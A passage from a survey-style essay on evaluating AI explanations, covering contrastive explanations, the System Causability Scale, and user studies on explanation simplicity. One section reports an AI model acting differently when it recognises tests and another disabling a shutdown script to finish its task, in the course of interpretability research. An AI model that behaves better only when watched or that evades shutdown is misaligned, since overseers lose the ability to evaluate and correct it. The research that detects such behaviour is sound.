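People can prefer an explanation that is less likely to be true. Miller describes an experiment about Cheryl, who has gained weight and suffers from fatigue and nausea. People preferred the explanation that Cheryl was pregnant to a combination of three separate causes. That may be sensible, since three causes occurring together are usually less probable than one. But in later experiments, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gave people figures showing that the combination of separate causes was more probable. Some still chose the single cause, and the combination had to be much more likely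 before people preferred it.

Miller argues that a system explaining its own decision doesn't have to infer the causes, because they are already known with certainty. This is true of Ana's bank, which can read its formula, but not of a large neural network. People who study such a network have to choose between rival hypotheses, as doctors do when diagnosing a patient, and they may prefer the neater one.

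AI researchers have borrowed Peter Lipton's terms, though not always with the same meaning. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, define the likeliness of an explanation E as P(X | E), the probability of the event X if E is true. A false explanation can get a perfect score on this measure. For example, if a curse made every bank refuse Ana, her refusal would be certain.

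### True answers that mislead

The main objection to this view is that an explanation shaped to its listener can mislead by leaving things out. Critics can point to Miller, who writes that if a system's goal is to win trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could in some cases matter more than telling them the true cause, and a less likely but more convincing explanation might be better. Defenders of faithfulness fear this kind of plausible falsehood.

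The usual reply is that choosing among true causes is not the same as saying something false. Every explanation leaves out most of the causes, and the bank is not deceiving Ana when it omits the invention of money. Van Fraassen's definition requires the stated reason to be true. So, more or less, do the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice thought people follow in cooperative conversation, which Miller recommends for explanations:

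- Quality: don't say what you believe is false or lack evidence for.
- Quantity: say as much as the conversation requires, and no more.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Miller likewise calls truth necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. However, Miller adds in a footnote that facts meet this condition if they are true or the listener considers them likely. The second option should go, because it would let a bank tell Ana whatever she already believed.

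Leaving things out can make an explanation clearer. In one experiment, psychologists told people how many hours a week a student studied and asked them to predict his grades. When the psychologists added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme, apparently because people assumed the extra facts mattered. The effect disappeared when another group learned that the facts had been picked at random. A bank that listed fifty minor factors might hide the important one in the same way.

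But the same assumption allows true statements to mislead. Suppose Ana earns €50,000, and the bank's formula also takes 10 points off everyone who lives in her district. Her score is 50 + 0 − 20 − 10 = 20, so the bank still refuses her. The bank truthfully tells her that it would have approved her if she had owed €5,000 less. It doesn't mention that it would also have approved her if she had lived in another district. Because she expects the bank to say as much as her question requires, she will probably conclude that her debt was the problem and not suspect that her address counted against her.

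An explanation from a machine may be especially likely to mislead people in this way. Miller reports an experiment in which people read accounts with false assumptions about a car accident. They later recalled these assumptions as facts if the account came from a neutral bystander, but not if it came from one of the drivers. Many people may see an algorithm as more like the bystander, even though it belongs to the bank.

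So the reply works only if the selection serves the person who asked. It helps if Ana can choose the contrast herself and ask further questions, as Miller recommends, but she can't ask about a deduction she doesn't suspect. The EU judgment offers some protection because people must be able to see which of their data a company used. If Ana saw her postcode among them, she would know to ask about it.

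An answer to a contrastive question can also be exact. Woods and colleagues study networks whose units output either zero or a weighted sum. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a single linear formula within each one. To explain why the network gave one output rather than another, their method starts in the region containing the real input and searches neighbouring regions until it reaches one that gives the other output. It then looks for the smallest set of conditions that separates the two. These conditions come from the network itself rather than a surrogate. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ regions. The method avoids listing them all, but it does not guarantee that the conditions it finds will be few enough for a person to read.

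## The view that an explanation is judged by the understanding it produces

An explanation can be exact and answer the right question without helping the person who asked to understand. People who hold the fourth view conclude that inspecting an explanation can't settle whether it is good, and that somebody has to find out what the person who received it understood from it.

Andreas Holzinger, a computer scientist at the Medical University of Graz, calls this effect causability. In 2019, he and his colleagues argued that causability is a property of a person, whereas explainability is a property of a system. They call a system explainable if it can highlight the parts of its input or workings that contributed to an output, even if nobody understands the highlighting. Causability is how far an explanation brings a human expert to a specified level of causal understanding, judged by its "effectiveness,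 efficiency and satisfaction" in a particular setting.

They modelled this on usability, which concerns how well particular people can do particular things with a product, rather than how many functions it has. They describe an effective explanation as having an adequate level of detail, an efficient one as taking minimal time and effort, and a satisfying one as seeming good enough to the user for making the decision. Their description of effectiveness is weaker than the definition, because an explanation can have the right amount of detail and still confuse its reader.

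Causability, as defined, depends on the explanation, the person and the setting together, so calling it "a property of a person" is also slightly misleading. The same heat map could have high causability for a radiologist and almost none for the patient.

### A pathologist explains a liver

Holzinger and colleagues separate three kinds of explanation: those doctors give one another in medical reports, those teachers give students, and scientific explanations in the strict sense, which derive facts from laws. They are concerned only with the first kind, in which doctors share so much training that they can leave most things unsaid.

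To show what such an explanation looks like, they asked an experienced pathologist what was relevant in the slides of one liver biopsy. The diagnosis was an inflamed, fatty liver, probably due to alcohol. The pathologist listed about a dozen observations, including fat in roughly 30% of the tissue and swollen cells surrounded by white blood cells. Asked how a pathologist examines livers in general, the pathologist gave them a long checklist to work through at increasing magnification.

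According to Holzinger and colleagues, the features on the checklist carry different weights in a diagnosis and contribute to it through causal relations that the expert has learned from training and experience. The pathologist's two lists leave out almost all of these weights and relations, which another pathologist could fill in but a patient could not.

A computer could print the same dozen observations, but its diagnosis would usually rest on correlations rather than a causal understanding of liver disease. Holzinger and colleagues therefore think that measuring the causability of a machine's explanation requires either a causal model or a mapping from the machine's model to human causal understanding. They say causability can always be measured when a person explains a diagnosis, because the explanation refers to a human model by definition. That claim seems too strong, since they also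 admit that experts sometimes can't explain their decisions.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

To say what causal understanding involves, they borrow three levels of question from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

- **Seeing**, P(y | x): what does a feature on the slide tell the pathologist about the disease?
- **Doing**, P(y | do(x)): will the patient recover if the doctor recommends a certain treatment?
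- **Imagining otherwise**: this patient had the treatment and recovered, but was the treatment the reason?

The pneumonia model described earlier can only answer questions at the level of seeing. Patients with asthma died less often, but a doctor can't tell from this what would happen if the hospital sent them home, or whether a particular survivor would have died without intensive care. Even a completely faithful explanation of the model wouldn't answer those questions.

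The definition of causability does not make clear whether questions about interventions and counterfactuals concern the model or the patient. Anyone who can run a model can answer such questions about the model by changing an input and running it again. Holzinger and colleagues, however, apply Pearl's levels to the patient. Holzinger (2021), in *Explainable AI and Multi-Modal Causability in Medicine*, wants experts to be able to ask a system "what if the cells are slightly bigger". The system can reply with a different output, which a doctor might easily mistake for a fact about livers.

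Holzinger also writes that understanding depends on what people already know and expect, so future interfaces should keep checking whether the user has understood. People do much of this checking with each other by reading facial expressions. Holzinger and two colleagues had already designed a questionnaire to use until such interfaces exist.

### Ten statements and a score

*Measuring the Quality of Explanations* (Holzinger, Carrington and Müller, 2020) introduced the System Causability Scale (SCS). A user rates ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the sum of the ratings divided by 50. As an illustration, a doctor from the Ottawa Hospital used it to rate the Framingham risk tool, which estimates a person's ten-year risk of coronary artery disease from facts such as age, smoking, cholesterol and blood pressure.

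| Statement, in paraphrase | Doctor's rating |
|---|---|
| 1. The data covered the known causal factors in enough detail | 3 |
| 2. I understood the explanations in the context of my work | 5 |
| 3. I could adjust the level of detail | 5 |
| 4. I needed no help to understand | 5 |
| 5. The explanations helped me understand causality | 5 |
| 6. I could use them with what I already knew | 3 |
| 7. I found no inconsistencies between them | 5 |
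| 8. Most people would soon learn to understand them | 3 |
| 9. I needed no further references, such as guidelines | 4 |
| 10. The explanations came promptly and efficiently | 5 |
| **Sum** | **43** |

The score is 43/50 = 0.86. Scores range from 10/50 = 0.20, when a user strongly disagrees with everything, to 1, and a user who is neutral throughout gives 0.60. Rescaling the range to run from 0 to 1 would change the doctor's score to (43 − 10)/40, or about 0.83, and the neutral score to 0.50.

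All ten statements in the SCS are favourable. The System Usability Scale of 1986, which inspired the SCS, alternates praise with complaints, such as that the system is "unnecessarily complex", and reverses the scoring for the complaints. Someone who ticks "agree" ten times without reading gets 50 out of 100 on the usability scale and 0.80 on the SCS.

The statements also count equally, although they concern very different things. Suppose a user strongly disagrees with statements 2 and 5, reporting that they neither understood the explanations nor learned anything about causes from them, but strongly agrees with the other eight. The score is 42/50 = 0.84, almost the same as the doctor's. These answers are unlikely, but they should not score that high on a measure of causal understanding.

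Holzinger and colleagues note that the ratings have an order, but the step from "strongly disagree" to "disagree" may not equal the step from "neutral" to "agree", so a researcher who treats them as ordinary numbers may choose the wrong statistical test. The same objection applies to adding the ratings up.

### Understanding reported and understanding achieved

The larger problem is that causability by definition requires a person to achieve causal understanding, but the scale records only whether the person reports it. Holzinger and colleagues are fairly open about this, describing their contribution as measuring "the user's perception of an explanation's utility".

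Perceptions can be wrong. For example, a reader who assumes that the surrogate's weight of 3 on *a* holds everywhere would sincerely agree with statements 2, 4 and 5 but still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's complaint about asking people to rate explanations also applies here, because people could give a fluent but false explanation a high score.

The reports are still a reasonable way to measure satisfaction, which is part of the definition. Low scores are probably more informative than high ones, since people who say they couldn't follow an explanation are usually right. The SCS is also very cheap to run, and the expense of a proper experiment is one reason so many explanation methods are never tested in one.

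### How well researchers have tested the questionnaires

Researchers soon used the scale outside medicine. *APOLLO* (2024) describes a tool that warns people about phishing emails, and its participants filled in the SCS for each of four kinds of warning. They had to say whether "the data included all relevant known causal factors", a question poorly suited to people who have just opened a suspicious email.

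The Italian version is the most careful adaptation of the scale so far. Attanasio and Mortezapour (2025), in *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users*, had two people translate the statements into Italian and a third translate them back, and sent the result to the scale's main developer. Then 15 experts said whether each statement was necessary. The measure of agreement is

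CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

where n is the number of experts who chose "necessary" and N is the number of experts. With 15 experts, the statement had to reach 0.49. Statement 8, about how quickly most people would learn, got 0.08 and was the only one they removed. That was sensible, because it asks users to guess about strangers.

The reported value for statement 5, on causality, is 0.55. Fifteen answers can't produce this number, because 11 votes for "necessary" give 0.47, which is too low to pass, and 12 give 0.60, which passes. Perhaps some experts skipped the question. Either way, the statement closest to the idea of causability had the weakest support of the nine that remained.

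The Italian score is the sum divided by 45. Without statement 8, the Ottawa doctor's ratings would give 40/45 = 0.89 instead of 0.86, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Five students thought aloud while answering, to check that the wording was clear. Attanasio and Mortezapour did not test whether people give similar answers on different days, which they ask others to do, or whether people with high scores understood more.

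Rival questionnaires have been tested more thoroughly. *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (Wijekoon, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2024) objects that the SCS was validated only in one small pilot study in medicine. The XEQ scale has 18 statements and covers a whole exchange with a system, including follow-up questions. Thirteen experts helped choose the statements, and 238 people then used the scale to rate either a good or a deliberately poor version of an explanation system. The study used two systems, one that recommended university courses and one that dealt with welfare applications.

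Answers to the 18 statements were closely correlated (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96). When 35 participants repeated the test four weeks later, their two sets of scores correlated at 0.76. The good explanations averaged 71 points out of 90 and the poor ones 58. Neutral answers throughout would give 54, so participants were, on average, mildly positive even about the deliberately poor explanations.

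These results show that the scale is consistent and, at least on average, distinguishes good versions from poor ones. But it still records opinions, and some of its statements give higher scores to persuasive explanations, such as the statements that the experience helped the user build trust in the system and that the information showed the system performs well. The explanations that revealed the husky classifier was detecting snow would have scored badly on both, because they worked by undermining trust in a bad model.

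Other studies come closer to checking questionnaire answers against an outside measure. *Development of a Human-Centred Psychometric Test for the Evaluation of Explanations* (2023) compared people's answers with quantitative metrics and also tested for consistency. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) collected objective and subjective measures from the same 286 people. Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, in *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales*, set out to measure how transparent a technology seems to its users and how much transparency they need, both reasonable subjects for a questionnaire.

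*The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) starts with the inputs that an explanation mentions. A loan applicant can make sense of a refusal based on low income, but a refusal based on low "character" would mean little to them. The paper offers two scales, one for numerical features and one for categorical ones, that rank features by how well users understand them. It defines understanding as grasping something well enough to explain it adequately to somebody else. A direct test would have users explain a feature to somebody and then question the listener.

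### Real tasks, simple tasks and no people at all

An influential paper had called for direct tests before the SCS existed. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of evaluation, the scheme that Schwalbe and Finzel later adopted in their survey:

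- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task. If an explanation is for doctors, doctors make diagnoses with it, and researchers count the errors. A useful comparison is how much explanations written by people help.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses people doing a simplified task. Participants can be members of the public, who cost less than doctors and are easier to find.
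- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. Researchers measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features in a model.

At the middle level, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three kinds of experiment. In the simplest, people see two explanations and choose the better one, which measures little more than plausibility. In a forward simulation task, they see an explanation and an input and predict what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a counterfactual simulation task, they also see the output and say what change would produce a different one.

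Someone who has only the surrogate 3a + 2b − 6 would answer some of these questions correctly. They would work out that raising the output from 6 to 7 by changing only a requires an a of about 2.33, and they would predict the output correctly at (2.1, 3), but not at (4, 5). The result of a simulation task therefore depends on which inputs the researchers choose, and testing only inputs near (2, 3) would make the explanation look perfect.

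Doshi-Velez and Kim allow evaluation without people mainly when earlier experiments with people have validated the proxy used in their place. They also accept it when a method is immature or an experiment would be unethical. Researchers who call a model readable because it has few terms rely on a proxy of this kind. People can very probably follow 15 terms more easily than 4,456, but the difference between 15 and 20 might not matter.

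They also proposed a way to find out which simple tests predict success at real tasks. Researchers would build a large table with tasks in the rows and explanation methods in the columns, and record in each cell how well people did the task with that method. Patterns in the table might then show what makes tasks alike. For example, a nurse and a moderator of online posts both judge single cases quickly, while a scientist may have days to study general patterns. The drawback, as they acknowledge, is that every cell requires an experiment in a real application.

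### What an explanation is worth to a decision

A small improvement can be hard to interpret, even in a well-run experiment. If doctors make 2% fewer errors with an explanation, the explanation may be poor, or the doctors may have had little room to improve. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) uses decision theory to tell these cases apart. It measures an explanation's value by how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision.

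Their example is a doctor deciding whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy. Doing no biopsy is worth 0.5 either way, a figure they chose for demonstration. The best policy is then to biopsy whenever the probability of disease is above one half.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. Someone who knows nothing else should never do a biopsy, and scores 0.5 on average. Now suppose scans divide the patients into two equal groups with risks of 70% and 10%. A perfect reasoner would do a biopsy on everyone in the high-risk group and nobody in the other, and would score (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Guo and colleagues separate three quantities:

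1. The theoretic value is the most that anyone could gain by using the information about each patient: 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1.
2. The human-complementary value is the part of this that doctors' own judgement has missed. If a perfect reasoner who saw only the doctors' decisions could score 0.56, then 0.04 remains.
3. The behavioural value is the change when doctors actually receive the explanation. If their average rises from 0.56 to 0.57, it is 0.01, a quarter of what remained.

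Researchers can estimate the theoretic value before they recruit participants. On real hospital data, Guo and colleagues estimated it at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, which left room for explanations to help. If every patient's risk had been close to 40%, no explanation could have improved the decisions much, and an experiment would not have been worth running.

They also prove that a perfect reasoner who already has the model's inputs gains nothing from an explanation computed from the inputs and the output, because it contains no new information. Explanations can therefore help only people who fail to extract everything from the information they have. However, the perfect reasoner in the proof knows exactly how inputs and outcomes are related. Ana does not know her bank's formula and cannot work it out from her own form, so the proof does not rule out that an explanation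 would help her.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) develops a related framework for models and explanations that supply information people lack. It measures the value of that information across all cases and in a single case. In its experiments, working with a model improved people's performance more when the model had more information that they had not already used.

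This approach requires a fact that researchers can eventually check and a way to score the choices. Guo and colleagues offer a worst-case analysis for when the right scoring is in doubt. The approach suits decisions about biopsies better than it suits a refused loan applicant, who may want an explanation to decide whether to complain, find another lender or stop worrying about the refusal.

### Interpretability researchers turn to testable tasks

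Researchers who study the insides of networks have had a similar argument about what counts as progress. In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up the aim of almost completely reverse-engineering networks. It would instead measure its progress on "proxy tasks", objective tests that stand in for a larger goal, such as catching a model that deceives its developers.

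The change followed a disappointing year with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express an activation as a combination of a few features, each ideally standing for one concept. For much of 2024, the team tried to make the re-expression more accurate without using more features. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges that it was unclear what a smaller error meant, or how small the error had to be.

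The team learned more when it tried to use the features. It had predicted that a classifier built from them would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Nanda writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

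One of the team's favourite examples comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave 0% of the time on tests because it had become good at recognising them. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on ordinary prompts, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. This was very useful to know, and the researchers could find it out without understanding how the model recognised tests.

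The example shows how much usefulness and understanding can differ, and critics have focused on this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticizes the approach for keeping the tools of interpretability but judging them by whether some metric changes: "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." A commenter on the original post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that researchers who demand quick results may miss the deepest ones.

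Nanda's team replies that a task can test understanding if researchers derive a prediction from their explanation and check it. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model might have been protecting itself or confused by conflicting instructions. After reading its written reasoning, the team guessed that it was confused. If so, a prompt stating that shutdown took priority over everything else should have solved the problem, and with such a prompt the model always complied.

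The team also warns against trusting the tasks too much. A lie detector that only notices when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and still miss every strategic deception.

### When a false account helps

The main objection to judging explanations by their results is that false explanations can produce good results. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of random highlights did, and something similar has happened in practice. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people used a model to help them spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME selected raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (uncertainty range 7 to 13), and highlighting random words raised it by 7 (range 3 to 10). The ranges overlap, so much of LIME's benefit may have been unrelated to what it revealed about the model.

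Random highlighting carries no information about why the model produced its output, so it isn't an explanation even in the minimal sense. It works more by drawing people's attention, which a coloured border could do just as well. One could still accept random highlighting if the only aim is to spot fake reviews, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that found faithfulness to be neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding.

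The better reply is to choose tasks that people can do well only if they have learned something true about the model. Random highlighting would not help anyone predict how the model would classify a new review, or which word to change to reverse that classification. In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues had a judge decide from a few of a model's internal features whether the model had learned from toxic comments. Features picked at random would presumably not have helped. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but the judge kept improving slightly with up to five, and never came close to using all the information available. The judge was a language model standing in for people, so the result is only preliminary to an experiment with humans.

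Researchers can also include a sham explanation as a control, as the hotel experiment did, and credit the real explanation only with any effect beyond that of the sham.

These precautions make it harder for a false account to succeed, but they can't rule it out, because every test covers a limited range of cases. Someone who mistakes the program that multiplies and halves for the one that keeps a running total will predict its output correctly until the numbers are too large for the device. Until then, researchers who tested only prediction would count the false belief as understanding. To catch it earlier, they would have to ask about the steps as well as the answers, and they would already need a faithful account of the program to mark the replies.

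## Are simpler explanations better understood?

The case for readable models assumes that people understand short explanations better than long ones. Anyone who judges explanations by measuring how well people understand them will want that tested. The answer also matters to those who care most about faithfulness, because every simplification leaves out part of what the model does. If readers could cope with more detail, explanations could be more faithful with little loss of understanding.

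An explanation can be simple because it has few lines, few unfamiliar terms, few inputs or few causes. These kinds of simplicity don't all affect readers in the same way.

### Recipes and medicines for aliens

A group from Harvard and Google Brain ran two rounds of experiments on whether simpler explanations are better understood, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Online participants read that a machine learning system had studied some aliens and learned which foods each one liked, or which medicines each one needed. The experiments used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Each question concerned a different alien, so what participants learned about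 one didn't help with the next.

The explanation was a set of rules, which the researchers wrote by hand to resemble the rules a program might learn. This rule, adapted from the recipe setting, can take two forms:

- **With a named concept:** "checking the news or coughing → windy", and on a later line, "weekend and windy → fruit and grains".
- **Written out:** "weekend and (checking the news or coughing) → fruit and grains".

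"Windy" has nothing to do with the weather here. It is only a label for an alien that is checking the news or coughing. Suppose it is the weekend and the alien is coughing. The researchers used three tasks:

1. **Simulate the output.** What should the system recommend? (Fruit and grains.)
2. **Verify a suggested output.** The system suggests an apple and rice. Does that fit the rules? (Yes. A dictionary on the screen listed rice as a grain.)
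3. **Judge a changed input.** If the alien stopped coughing and did something else, would it still be satisfied with the apple and rice? (Not under this rule, unless it was checking the news.)

The 2018 round used only the second task and recruited 600 people. The 2019 round used all three tasks and recruited 900. The researchers dropped people who failed the practice questions, which left 452 in 2018 and 367 in 2019. They wanted to remove participants who were clicking through for the money, but they probably also removed some who couldn't follow the rules, so the results describe fairly capable readers.

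The table shows how many seconds each change added, among people who answered correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Narayanan and colleagues, recipes | Same, medicines | Lage and colleagues, recipes | Same, medicines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of writing them out | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
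| One more repetition of the input conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Only the two rows about concepts are statistically significant in all four columns. Designers of rule sets work hard to avoid repetition, but it had very little effect, and Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry more about length and new concepts. Increasing the length from 2 lines to 10 added nearly half a minute in 2018 but only 8 or 9 seconds in 2019.

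Complexity affected accuracy much less than speed. In the 2019 study, no change to the explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. In the medicine setting of the 2018 study, people made slightly more mistakes with longer explanations and slightly fewer with more new concepts, perhaps because the concepts made them concentrate. The researchers had told everyone to put accuracy ahead of speed, so harder explanations mostly slowed people down, but they might have led to more mistakes under a deadline.

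Participants also rated difficulty. The 2019 scale ran from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). Each new concept raised the rating by about 0.2 and each extra line by 0.05. The ratings broadly followed the response times, but participants earned more per hour if they finished sooner, which may have made them dislike slow explanations.

The task affected speed and accuracy more than most changes to the rules did. In the 2019 experiments on length, judging the effect of a changed input took 14 to 21 seconds longer than simulating an output, and the odds of a correct answer were about a fifth as high. A loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed a refusal is asking the hardest of the three kinds of question.

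### Why a new name slows readers down

The researchers had expected names to help, because a name replaces a long phrase. The names didn't help, partly because each one needs a line to define it. The explanations in these experiments contained three new concepts on average. Three extra lines would account for at least three-quarters of the delay using the 2018 estimate of time added per line, but well under half using the 2019 estimate. The rest may come from having to find the definition, remember it and return to the rule.

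A name that readers already know can instead make an explanation easier to follow. Both papers give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA if you have heard of the three agencies. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people simulate a program faster.

"Windy" was therefore close to a worst case, an arbitrary label that a participant needed for only one alien. A doctor who learns a new term from a diagnostic tool might use it for years, which could make the time spent learning it worthwhile. The experiments show that people need extra time for unfamiliar concepts at first, but they don't establish that explanations should avoid concepts.

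### Apartment prices with the workings showing

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Participants saw a model with either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, were visible to some participants and hidden from others. All four versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

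The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 for each version of the model and 252 who had no model. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at simulating it, while those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were worst, behind even those who saw no workings. The researchers hadn't planned that last comparison, but a second experiment gave the same result with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels. Showing people how a model works seems to help them predict its output only when the model uses few features.

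Understanding the simple model did not make people follow it more closely, even though it was more accurate than they were. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were as far from its predictions as other participants' estimates were from those of a hidden model with eight features. In the first experiment, participants did report slightly more confidence in the simple, visible model, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. A third experiment, with 1,000 people, measured how far participants moved from their first guess towards the model's prediction, and again found no significant difference.

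Seeing the model's coefficients made people worse at catching a serious mistake. The model overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected the price less than people who couldn't. This disadvantage disappeared in the third experiment, where people guessed all the prices before they saw the model. It returned in the fourth experiment, which had 800 people, but essentially vanished among those who saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

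Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. But the fourth experiment used only the two-feature model, and two coefficients are not much information. Perhaps people understood the model well enough to apply its rule themselves, and so repeated its mistakes. In a pilot, participants made a first guess before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see the two coefficients guessed closer to it.

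The researchers chose the odd apartments because they could see from the same workings that the model would overvalue bathrooms. A simple model can help someone looking for its faults even if it doesn't help someone estimating a price.

### Simple explanations feel right

People may believe simple explanations are better understood partly because they like them. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to explain an alien's two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one each. When students weren't told how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease.

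In a second experiment, 144 students also learned how common each disease was. In the most extreme version, 50 of 750 aliens had the single disease, 610 had the second disease, and 620 had the third. If the diseases are independent, about 67% of aliens have both the second and third diseases, and 7% have the single one. More than a third of the 18 students who saw this version still found the single disease a more satisfying explanation. Across all versions, students chose as if they had started out believing the simple explanation was about four times as likely as the complex one. They could overcome this preference when the evidence for the complex explanation was unambiguous.

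Simplicity here means fewer causes, not necessarily fewer words. *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* distinguishes between counting every cause and counting only those that the explanation leaves unexplained. By the second count, a long chain of events that starts from one cause is as simple as a short one. People's preference for simpler explanations also depends on how the causes are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, which studied 544 adults, the preference was strongest when a one-cause explanation competed with a two-cause explanation for two separate effects, and it reversed for another arrangement of causes.

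People also tend to overrate what they understand. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment, in which participants rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener, from 1 to 7. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Afterward, they rated their understanding lower. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

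*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one possible reason, which is that people mistake knowing how to use a thing for knowing how it works. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. The attempt may shake their confidence more generally, so a lower rating may not always mean that they have found a particular gap in their knowledge.

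### The same gap with AI explanations

In 2021, Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion in explainable AI. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), people who had seen an AI system's explanations felt they understood its behaviour but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) separately tested what people learned from the information in an explanation and what they wrongly inferred about things it left out. Participants better understood the explanations they called easy, but those explanations also misled them more. Short explanations did not always feel easy, though. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than pictures of the model's decision boundary, and not detailed enough.

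By contrast, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports one in which showing people a model's workings improved their test results but didn't significantly change how well they felt they understood it. The survey's other results are mixed. In one set of tests, LIME on tabular data was the only kind of explanation that improved people's predictions. In another study, people were better at predicting a black box with no explanation than a readable model with Shapley values.

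If easy explanations mislead by what they omit, one remedy is to add to them. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) proposes identifying what an explanation leaves unspecified and pairing that explanation with a second one. The combined explanation would be longer, so the version people understand best may not be the one they find easiest. Similarly, Lage and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked.

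### When a language model writes the explanation

The effect of length matters more now that language models can produce fluent explanations as long as anyone wants. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this effect with 179 people and three models that newer ones have since replaced (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o). Participants read a model's explanation of its answer to a question and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

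People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind had about 9 words and only stated the model's confidence. The probability that people rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of confidence, where 0.5 is chance.

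These texts argued for an answer rather than describing how the model had reached it, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people understood the model. It does show that length alone can make readers more confident. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence was more useful. People's judgements were more accurate in the cases that Steyvers and colleagues selected for this match.

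Two newer studies report that people like explanations written by language models. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants compared written explanations with highlighted words, both meant to show why a system had marked a review as fake. On a scale where 0 meant "about the same", the written explanations scored 1.31 for understandability and 1.33 for satisfaction. Their advantage was smallest for mental effort.

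*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gave 128 people written explanations of the charts that explanation methods produce. Afterwards, 80 described a gain in understanding, trust or both, and 21 said their trust in the model fell or did not change. Some took 5 minutes and others 36, but the time they spent was unrelated to how much they felt they understood. Participants were reporting their own understanding, and the earlier experiments give good reason not to treat such reports as evidence that people could predict what the model would do.

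### What readers already know

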